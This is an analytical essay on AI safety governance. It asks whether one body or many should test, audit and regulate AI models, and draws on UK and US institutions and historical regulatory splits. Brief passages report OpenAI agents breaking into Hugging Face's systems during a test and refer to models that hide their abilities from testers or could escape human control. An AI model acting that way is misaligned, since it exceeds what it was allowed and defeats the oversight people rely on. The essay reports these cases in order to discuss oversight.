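# One AI safety body or many: how safety work is divided and coordinated

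## What safety initiatives do and what a single body could mean

A safety initiative, in the broad sense, is an organisation or standing programme whose task is to reduce some harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Many now exist, including government offices that test AI models, international networks, companies that write tests or carry out audits, and non-profit groups that do research or press for new rules. No authority oversees all of them. People who study the field disagree about whether this is a weakness that one strong body could fix or a sensible division of labour that only needs better cooperation.

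The idea of one international body is older than most of these organisations. Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich democracies (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). Governments later set up their own AI safety institutes, which are technical bodies that test AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States launched theirs in November 2023. Japan, Canada, the European Union, South Korea and Singapore followed within about a year, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, a survey from around the end of 2024.

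The American institute has had three names. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, and it began as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name reflects an executive order of late September 2026, which tells federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The order gives the new phrase the same meaning as the old statutory one, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISSI therefore deals with the AI systems that exist today, whereas researchers normally keep the word "superintelligence"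 for a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability. (Canada's institute also shortens its name to CAISI, which does not help.)

### Nine kinds of work

Safety work includes at least nine functions:

- Research: Canada's institute runs studies through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, in which academics choose the questions, alongside projects that the government directs.
- Standards: NIST has put out CAISSI's key practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate models.
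- Model testing: CAISSI and the company Scale AI built a set of 600 chemistry questions to find out how much help a model gives with work that could serve good or bad ends.
- Incident reporting: the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, plans a system through which developers will warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions).
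- Auditing: six companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety.
- Enforcement: the EU's AI Office can investigate a suspected breach of the EU's AI Act and ask the developer to correct it.
- Scientific assessment: the UK institute published the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, a review of the evidence on advanced models and their risks.
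- Funding: the UK institute has offered researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on what it calls systemic AI safety.
- Advocacy: more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them.

Model testing comes up in almost every argument about how to organise the field, and DualChem shows what a test involves. It is a benchmark, meaning a standardised test, made up of the chemistry questions from CAISSI and Scale. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are realistic, and they are ambiguous because a procedure for making a useful substance may also serve to make a dangerous one. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed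 them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time). According to the company's own figures, reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models answered about half the questions correctly and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even the questions they had classed as potentially dangerous.

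For that benchmark, the government chose chemistry, and Scale wrote and ran the questions. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the analysis and any policy decision must stay with the government. Even a single test involves several jobs, and an outside company can do some of them without taking over the function.

An audit is broader than a test. A tester examines the model, while an auditor examines whether the company has the controls it claims to have and whether staff follow them. In practice, the roles can overlap. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want embedded evaluators to assess the systems, any serious incidents, and the companies' training, deployment and oversight practices, which would combine testing, incident investigation and auditing.

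The functions also depend on each other's output. Incident reports from two countries are hard to compare unless both use the same categories, which somebody has to write first. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in July 2026 that learning from incidents collectively becomes nearly impossible without shared taxonomies of failure and misuse. An enforcement office needs test results in a form it can act on. Whoever assigns these functions to separate organisations then has to coordinate them.

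### Safety and ethics

AI safety usually means preventing harm that comes from a model's abilities or from a failure to control it, such as help with a biological weapon, an attack on a computer network, or a system that acts outside its instructions. AI ethics usually means fairness, privacy, accountability and the effects of AI on work and inequality. Almost all the tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* concern safety. CAISSI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

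Digital Watch reports that critics of the institutes object to this sort of focus because a narrow idea of safety pushes aside unethical uses, economic disruption and social inequality. It also says the UK approach may not cover algorithmic bias and data privacy. The complaint has force only if nobody else does the neglected work. A data protection authority can deal with privacy whether or not a safety institute does, so the objection is partly about who covers what the institutes leave out.

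Many problems belong to both fields. The safety declaration that governments signed at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 names disinformation among the risks that frontier models may amplify. Japan's institute works on both disinformation and cybersecurity. NIST's AI Consortium, which has about 280 members, has one task group for bias in generative tools and another for chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Language is a less obvious case. The Atlantic Council points out that evaluation methods from a handful of countries do not always capture how a system performs elsewhere, and that many languages remain underrepresented. If testers check a model's refusals only in English, speakers of other languages get less protection, which is unfair to them and makes the safety test incomplete.

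Some organisations do not separate safety from ethics. In July 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partners, announced a common standard for judging whether AI systems are "ethical, safe and trustworthy." A body with that remit needs lawyers, social scientists and people who know particular communities, as well as the chemists and security specialists that CAISSI needs. Anyone who proposes a single AI safety body has to say which of the two remits they mean.

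### How many functions, and how many bodies for each

The phrase "one body or many" combines two separate questions. The first is how many functions a single organisation should have. Dividing functions among different bodies is specialisation. The second is how many organisations should perform the same function. Having several do so is duplication, which can be useful, as when a patient gets a second opinion from another doctor.

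Two officials could both support "more than one body" and design quite different systems. One might want separate organisations to test new models before release, collect incident reports and punish breaches, because she expects developers to speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine them. She might still want only one testing organisation, because each additional tester gives another group of people access to an unreleased and possibly dangerous model. She would then favour specialisation but oppose duplication. Her colleague might want one agency with all three powers, so that a bad test result leads straight to an order, but still insist that two outside laboratories repeat the agency's tests in case it has missed something.

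The number of organisations is a poor guide to how safety work is divided. Four organisations may each do a different job, or they may all do the same one. If one of them closes, the first arrangement loses a whole function, while the second loses a quarter of its checks.

Actual practice mixes the two. In November 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its biological, cyber and software abilities. NIST had already said, when it announced the US institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, that the institute would give the companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British partners. By June 2026 the US body had also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands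 Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Such agreements let one tester cover more companies but do not by themselves add a second tester.

The evaluators' open letter calls for both specialisation and duplication in the same sentence. The signatories want each company to embed several specialist evaluation organisations across a range of risk areas, each with deep expertise in its own area. They also want evaluators to be free to report how their conclusions differ. This requires duplication, because such differences are informative only where at least two organisations have examined the same question. A company could embed several evaluators without arranging for any of their work to overlap.

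Whether two bodies duplicate each other also depends on how narrowly a function is defined. Suppose one laboratory tests models for chemical risk and another for cyberattack. They duplicate each other if the function is "testing", but only the first performs it if the function is "testing for chemical risk". The American government also divides evaluations by whether they are classified. CAISI leads the unclassified ones and coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies. A meaningful comparison has to define each function by both the activity and the harm it addresses.

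### Centralisation, fragmentation and regime complexes

The academic literature uses different terms, taken from the study of treaties and international organisations. Cihon and colleagues use "centralisation" for cases where one umbrella body has authority over how an issue is governed. They define fragmentation as a patchwork of international organisations and institutions that focus on one issue area but differ in scope, membership and often rules. A regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in some area, so it may or may not have its own organisation. A regime complex consists of at least three international regimes that deal with the same issue, share some members and may interfere with one another.

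They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, "not a binary choice." World trade is highly, though not entirely, centralised under the World Trade Organization, while the hundreds of environmental agreements have no such centre. Without a global government, some fragmentation will always remain, so the useful question is how much. They also admit that "decentralisation" can sound attractive while "fragmentation" sounds harmful, and they try to use these words only as descriptions.

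These definitions do not separate specialisation from duplication. An issue becomes less centralised both when states give testing to one organisation and enforcement to another and when two organisations run the same test. A finding that fragmentation does harm in some field therefore does not show whether specialisation or duplication caused the harm. This limits how far one can apply the authors' trade-offs for treaties, such as greater political power against slowness and brittleness, to the design of a testing programme.

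An umbrella body may do all the work itself, or it may hold authority over many organisations that do the work. It also doesn't have to cover all of AI. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body could take on only high-risk uses such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, or only the computing hardware on which AI depends. In a well-known objection to a single body, Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK institute, said in 2024 that no one institution could address every problem AI presents and that to create one "would be like duplicating government itself," as quoted by Digital Watch. He is surely right about a body responsible for every harm from AI in hospitals, banks, schools and armies, but his argument does not apply to a body that only tests frontier models, or to one that tests them and enforces rules on their developers.

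The most useful sense of "single body" is between these extremes, with one organisation having authority over most safety functions for a given territory or class of AI systems. The EU's AI Office comes closest. Its safety unit evaluates models, and the Office also draws up codes of practice with developers and scientists and can investigate breaches of the AI Act, though its authority covers only the EU.

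The United States, by contrast, divides the work among several bodies. CAISSI tests models by voluntary agreement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is to build the incident-reporting system. Developers will hire private firms as external auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House; CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates. The Justice Department is responsible for enforcement, and in November 2026 it announced its own task force to centralise that work within the department. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force organises criminal and civil cases that involve AI, keeps offices from conflicting over the same investigation,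 and may ask them to notify it before they open a case or seek charges.

Such a coordinator should not count as a single body in the sense above, and some people want coordination so that nobody has to build one. The Atlantic Council proposes a federated network modeled on the internet, in which independent institutions share standards and methods without a central authority. The analogy is reasonable for exchanging methods but weaker for enforcement, because a shared technical standard gives nobody the power to stop a release.

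### The main bodies in December 2026

The international bodies mostly exchange knowledge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members and completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute. The same month, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes technical standards for many industries, including AI, and critics have complained that the safety institutes overlap with its work.

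| Body | Type | Main functions | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | International network | Shared testing methods | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | International forum | Discussion of cooperation and good practice | None |
| ISO | International standards body | Standards | None; standards bind only where a law or contract adopts them |
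| EU AI Office | Regional regulator | Enforcement, model testing, codes of practice | Investigates breaches of the AI Act and requests correction |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | National, government | Model testing, research, funding | None over developers |
| CAISSI (US) | National, government | Model testing, voluntary standards | None over developers; works by agreement |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | National, temporary task force | Policy recommendations, incident-reporting system | No new rules at its first meeting |
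| Justice Department Super Intelligence Task Force (US) | National, government | Coordination of enforcement | Works through prosecutors, who apply existing law |
| NIST AI Consortium (US) | Government and industry | Measurement and evaluation methods | None |
| Scale AI | Company | Test design | None |
| Partnership on AI | Non-profit | Guidance, assessment of responsible practice | None |

Only the AI Office and the Justice Department can enforce the law against a developer. The AI Office applies a law about AI, while American prosecutors apply general criminal and civil law to conduct involving AI, usually after harm or fraud has occurred. The Super Intelligence Force may yet change the American approach. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, and its 120 days end in February 2027, though the charter allows the government to extend the work or hand it to another body.

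## Dividing oversight by type of harm and by job

Many countries leave AI to the authorities that already oversee medicines, banks, employers or personal data. Defenders of narrow public overseers like these make two main arguments. The first is that overseers need very different expertise, evidence and legal powers for different kinds of harm. The second is that some jobs conflict, so an organisation that does both is tempted to do one of them badly.

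### Who could judge three different harms

Suppose an employer's software shortlists 300 of 1,000 male applicants but only 180 of 1,000 female applicants. The women's selection rate is 18%, which is 60% of the men's rate of 30%. American enforcement agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as a sign of discrimination (the "four-fifths rule"), but the employer may be able to justify the gap by showing that the job requires what the software measures. An investigator therefore needs to know discrimination law and something about the job, and to have the power to demand the applicants' records. In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate the employer, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can investigate how the software used applicants' personal data.

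Software that looks for cancer in medical scans needs a different examination. Suppose it finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, it will flag 90 who are ill and 495 who are not, so only about 15% of the people it flags have the disease. That may be acceptable if the next step is a second scan, but much less so if it is surgery. Only clinicians can make that judgement, and they need results from patients like those treated at the hospital that will use the software. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has clinicians and can take a device off the market.

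To judge whether a model might assist cyberattacks, testers give it a practice network to break into, with the developer's safeguards on and then off, and compare the result with what attackers can already do unaided. Applicant records and patient trials would not help with this. Some of the information needed for the comparison is secret. In Britain, the people best placed to do this testing are at the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The Centre said in November 2026 that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

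The right time for a check also depends on the type of harm. A tribunal can compensate a rejected applicant months later, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so a check for dangerous abilities has to come before release.

All this shows that the three harms need different specialists, but not necessarily different organisations, because one large agency could have a department for each. The better argument for separate organisations is that existing regulators already have the sector knowledge and would have to keep it. For example, if a new AI agency approved the software inside a medical scanner, the medicines regulator would still have to approve the scanner, so two bodies would have to examine one machine.

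### One model in three sectors

The main objection to narrow overseers is that a general-purpose model is used in every sector, so each regulator sees only one use of it rather than the model as a whole.

A developer might sell access to one model, and three customers might build tools on it. A recruitment agency's tool ranks CVs, a hospital's sorts referral letters by urgency, and a bank's answers customers and tries to spot those in financial trouble. The equality and data protection regulators can examine the agency's tool. The medicines regulator can examine the hospital's if it counts as a medical device, and the Financial Conduct Authority can examine the bank's.

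A good deal of the work gets done three times. Each customer has to find out where the developer stores personal data, whether it trains new models on that data, how well it keeps out intruders and how often the model invents facts. The answers are much the same for all three, since they concern the same company and the same model. Any regulator that inspects a customer then reads the same documents again. (The ICO covers every sector, so it might at least recognise paperwork it had seen before.)

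Other faults go unnoticed. Suppose the model invents a detail in one document out of every 10,000. If the agency processes 2,500 documents a month, the hospital 5,000 and the bank 7,500, they can expect about three, six and nine such errors a year. Most will look like ordinary clerical mistakes. Someone who saw all 18 might notice a pattern, but each sector regulator sees at most the errors in its own sector. A regulator that suspected the model could tell the hospital to stop using it, but only the developer could repair it. The developer can also change all three tools overnight with an update, after the regulators have finished checking them.

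The largest gap is in overseeing abilities that none of these customers uses. A bank has no reason to ask whether its chatbot could plan an attack on a power station. Some harm occurs before a model has any customers. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights cites the incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. No regulator of hospitals, banks or employers would have had reason to examine those agents.

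Narrow mandates cause similar problems in international bodies. When the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, its peace and security mandate excluded social, economic and labour effects from the discussion, and many members worried about intruding on other UN agencies' work. According to an opinion piece in IPS Journal, "when everyone is in charge, no one is." This criticism is fair for a danger that no agency covers, but it is weaker for labour, which has had its own UN agency for decades.

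Dividing oversight also makes staffing harder. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organisations must each hire machine learning experts, who are in short supply. They were writing about international bodies, but a dozen national regulators face the same problem. With small teams spread across them, each regulator may lack the skill to question a developer's claims.

The objection holds against a system made up only of sector regulators, but sector regulators are still needed. An overseer of models could find the invented details and the hidden ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it couldn't decide whether the hospital's urgency ranking is good enough for children with rare diseases, because that depends on the hospital's patients, staff and back-up procedures. So both the model and its uses need oversight. The EU has roughly this arrangement, with the AI Office responsible for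 general-purpose models and national authorities for most uses.

Cihon and colleagues also answer the stronger claim that AI is too varied for any single body to regulate. They note that energy and the environment are just as hard to define, yet governments commonly have ministries for both.

### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing regulators

The United Kingdom has sector regulators but no overseer of AI models. At least 13 of its regulators have some responsibility for AI and none deals with AI alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Several of them coordinate through a joint forum. When ministers proposed this approach in 2023, they argued that it would be flexible and agile and would encourage innovation, according to lawyers writing in Mondaq. The lawyers doubted at the time that it would work smoothly, and expected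 uncertainty for businesses, inconsistent decisions and problems that fell between regulators.

An earlier review of AI in the public sector had supported this approach, concluding that the UK did "not need a new AI regulator" and that existing regulators must adapt, as ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* reported. The main regulators later told a Commons committee that they were well placed to cope, but the committee still welcomed a government plan to find out whether they needed new powers, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

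The most thorough criticism came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses of Parliament. It opened an inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions, held ten hearings and reported on 14 September 2026. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that many regulators deal with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", so people suffer harm and cannot get redress.

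Its complaint about timing is more serious. British laws that could apply to AI mostly apply when somebody deploys a system. Regulators cannot test a system before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Large developers can also pass liability on to their customers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot the risk. In the example above, the hospital could be liable for a fault that only the developer could have found.

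The committee wants an AI bill that would sort systems by risk and require prior approval for those that seriously threaten human rights. The bill would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques. It would also ban very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those able to escape human control (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, monitor harms, receive complaints and punish wrongdoing, and could take systems off the market.

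It is debatable how far the evidence supports a single regulator. The law gives no one the power to test AI systems before release, but Parliament could give that power to an existing body. At a hearing in February 2026, regulators told the committee that money was the biggest obstacle and that legal powers alone would not be enough. The ICO said that it did not find the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulators tend to defend their own territory, which makes their testimony slightly less persuasive. But a new agency would also need money and specialists, and it would probably recruit many of those specialists from the bodies it was meant to relieve.

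Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, raise the opposite worry in *AI & Human Rights*. They warn that one regulator for every sector could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how fields such as health care and legal services use AI, and could treat them alike. Their worry applies to oversight of the hiring tool and the cancer software, but much less to a regulator that deals only with model developers.

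In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, the peer Chris Holmes argues for a single bill that covers the whole economy. His private member's bill is a compromise between 13 regulators and one. It would set up an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps, leaving most of the sector work with them.

### What the government has said

Before the inquiry began, the government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed. A witness complained, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the government had described the planned bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A bill with that scope would have done little about systems already in use.

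The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), had given the government's general position in a September letter to the chair of the Commons business committee. He wrote that it was examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework need to respond" and keeping the full range of interventions under consideration.

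On 12 October, Narayan (2026) went further in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" and citing the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that laws need expert institutions to support them. The example partly supports narrow overseers, since the inspectors specialised in factories. But four inspectors could hardly visit every mill, and 13 thinly staffed regulators might have the same problem with AI.

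Later that month the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If Parliament accepts it, the clause could address part of the Joint Committee's complaint without creating a new regulator.

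Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, Cyprus Mail reported. On 30 November he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee should help ministers agree, but it gives no regulator new powers.

### Two American cases of conflicting jobs

By then a second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had asked for an AI regulator on different terms. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal access to models and of any power to stop a release. The committee wants a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers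 would decide how much risk society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause risky training runs, block a release or suspend a service.

Having an institute test models and a separate body order their withdrawal divides the work by job rather than by type of harm. The split keeps developers willing to give the institute access. It also avoids a conflict of interest, because an organisation that had ordered a company to withdraw a model would be embarrassed to find a mistake in its own test.

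The best-known example of one agency holding conflicting jobs comes from nuclear power. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage a private nuclear industry and license its reactors for safety. The same commissioners did both jobs, and they knew strict rules would raise the cost of the plants they hoped to see built. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own engineers, complained that it was too lenient about reactor safety.

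Congress abolished the commission through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled licensing and safety, and an Energy Research and Development Administration took over the development work. The Act also gave the regulator its own research office, so it did not have to rely on the promoters of nuclear power for evidence.

The reform worked less well than its supporters had hoped. The new regulator inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and many of its habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator's practices, even though the split had removed its official duty to promote the industry. Having more bodies also does not guarantee independence from industry. Cihon and colleagues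 observe that a single body gives lobbyists a single target, but that where there are many bodies, powerful companies and states can afford to send people to all of them.

American aviation had a different conflict, between making rules and investigating accidents. When the National Transportation Safety Board began work in 1967, it depended on the Department of Transportation for money and administrative support. That department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes air safety rules and certifies aircraft. An investigator may well find that the FAA approved a bad design or ignored a warning.

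Something similar happened with the DC-10 airliner. In 1972 a cargo door burst open in flight near Detroit, and the crew managed to land. The Board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

Congress made the Board fully independent through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect the following year. Lawmakers reasoned that the Board would have to criticise other agencies and could not do this properly from inside one of them. The Board still cannot fine an airline, and it does not write or change safety rules, so it has no rules of its own to defend. It publishes recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must answer them in writing within 90 days. The FAA can therefore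 refuse a recommendation, but it has to do so in public.

### Which AI jobs conflict in the same way

**Promotion and regulation.** Almost every government wants both a prosperous AI industry and a safe one. Britain's autumn 2026 Budget put more than £700 million into AI, including over £415 million for security and £60 million for a Sovereign AI Fund, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the industry's trade association, techUK. Funding both from one Budget is fine, but it would be a problem if the same officials chose which British companies to support and then decided whether those companies' models were safe enough to sell. The Atomic Energy Commission was in roughly that position.

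Gifts can create a milder form of the conflict. The Budget also set up a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are to give up to £200 million in model credits and access. Scientists who study how AI might help someone make a biological weapon need to use the best models. But they may also have to publish findings that hurt the companies supplying those models, and an initiative that relied on such gifts would risk losing them.

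Members of the business committee think Britain could sell AI assurance, meaning tests and other checks on AI systems, abroad. This idea deserves the same caution, because a body that promoted British testing firms abroad while choosing the tests for British law would have a reason to prefer whatever those firms sell.

**Rule-setting and accident investigation.** The Joint Committee's single regulator would have a conflict of interest when investigating accidents, because it would also write codes of practice and grant the prior approval that the bill would require for high-risk systems. If a system it had approved did serious harm, the regulator would have to judge whether its own code or approval was at fault. Parliament could avoid this by having a small independent board investigate serious accidents and leaving the regulator its other powers. The board would need the right to see company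 records and publish its findings, but not the power to punish anyone.

An AI testing company has a reason to be lenient with developers if it also sells them help with the problems its tests uncover. Financial auditors have faced much the same temptation. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing its accounts and about $27 million for other services, so a harsh audit put more than the audit fee at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids auditors to sell most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

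Government institutes can end up judging their own work, even though they do not charge developers a consulting fee. The American institute agreed to give companies feedback on safety improvements, and Burnham has offered developers the British institute's expertise. An engineer who helped to design a safeguard will be slow to see its flaws. Creating a new organisation to solve this seems excessive, since the institute could have a different team do the final test.

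Other jobs belong together, such as inventing new ways to test models and carrying out the tests. Researchers learn a lot from running the tests, and testers need the researchers because models change so fast. To decide whether to combine two jobs, it helps to ask whether honest work on one would damage the organisation's interests in the other. An honest safety finding hurts an agency that also promotes the industry, but it doesn't hurt a research group, which may be able to publish it.

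Separation also takes more time and staff. Under the business committee's plan, the regulator would have to wait for the institute's evidence before it could block a release, perhaps with only days to spare. The regulator could hire its own testers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its research office, but it would be competing with the AI Security Institute for the same people. Even the institute, one of the strongest groups of its kind in any government, has only a little over a hundred technical experts.

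## Dividing research and advocacy among non-profit groups

Nobody can assign and reassign work among non-profit groups as Parliament can among regulators. Each research institute or campaign chooses its own work from what its donors will pay for. Ten groups can end up working on one problem while none work on another, even when every group has chosen sensibly.

### How sensible choices can add up badly

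In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all use X-rays because they agree that this gives any one chemist the better chance. But only model-building could have found the structure, so they still haven't found it.

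Kitcher's chemists would have done better as a community if a few had used the method they all thought worse. His historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force was strong enough to move the continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence was against them at the time.

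An invented example illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose ten AI safety groups want to detect models that hide their abilities from testers, and there are two independent approaches, A and B. If n groups work on an approach, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − 0.5^n) for A and 0.3(1 − 0.5^n) for B. These chances approach ceilings of 60% and 30%, and each extra group halves the remaining gap. One group gives A a 30% chance and two give it 45%, but the tenth adds only about 0.06 percentage points.

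A group that only wants to be on a successful approach will always choose A, because even alone on A it would have a 0.30 chance, which B cannot reach with any number of groups. So all ten choose A, and the chance that something works is about 0.60. If four of them moved to B, A's chance would fall only to 0.59, while B's would rise from 0 to 0.28. The chance that both fail would then be 0.41 × 0.72, or 0.29, which leaves a 0.71 chance that at least one works.

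| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

The first group to switch to B produces more than half of the gain. After that, the exact split hardly matters, so a field doesn't need a precise plan as long as at least one group works on B.

It can still be right to put everyone on one approach. If the field had only two groups, putting both on A would give a 45% chance of success, while putting one on each approach would give about 40%. Kitcher's algebra supports this more generally. Division is more likely to help when there are many workers, when a method improves quickly as people join it, and when the two methods have fairly similar prospects. He also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which would make division look even better here,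 with a best result of about 87%. Real approaches may well differ from the example in the opposite direction, making division look worse. If A and B rest on the same false assumption, they will fail together (a common-cause failure), so work on B will offer little protection against the failure of A.

Kitcher proposes using people's ambition to solve this. Suppose each successful approach carries a prize, and every group working on it is equally likely to win. With all ten groups on A, each has about a 6% chance of a prize, while a group that moves to B alone has a 15% chance. Groups would keep moving until seven were on A and three on B, when none could gain by switching and the field's chance of success would be 70%. The hope of getting credit in an uncrowded area may have a similar effect without a formal prize.

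Ambition doesn't draw groups to an approach that needs a critical mass. If approach B produced nothing until four groups had joined, the first group to switch would be wasting its time. Kitcher suggests that heads of laboratories can solve this problem because they take many people with them when they switch. A funder could solve it for non-profits by paying several groups to start on B together.

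### Whether research groups should talk less

Groups can also crowd onto one approach because they hear about each other's results too quickly. Using a computer simulation, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' experiments (*The communication structure of epistemic communities*, 2007).

In the simulation, doctors choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old treatment's success rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In every round, each doctor uses the treatment she thinks is better, then updates her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Only doctors who use the new treatment produce data about it. If everyone hears every result, all of them can drop the new treatment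 after an early run of bad luck, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring in which each hears only from two neighbours, news of the bad results spreads slowly, and some doctors are likely to still be using the new treatment when the results improve.

The simulated communities that talked less were also slower to agree. A later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009), found that strong initial opinions can protect a minority view much as limited communication does. When a community had both, however, the disagreement never ended.

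*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation over a much wider range of conditions. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2% when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Adding doctors also shrank the advantage. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% success rate, the fully connected community reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs, compared with 100% for the ring. The connected community took 20 rounds on average, while the ring took 1,977.

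So the benefit appears only when researchers are few, when each collects little data at a time, and when the rival theories are hard to tell apart. Parts of AI safety may well meet these conditions, since a few small groups may work on a question with experiments that do not clearly favour either side. But the model matches AI safety only loosely, because every trial in the model is plainly a success or a failure, whereas safety researchers often disagree about what would count as success.

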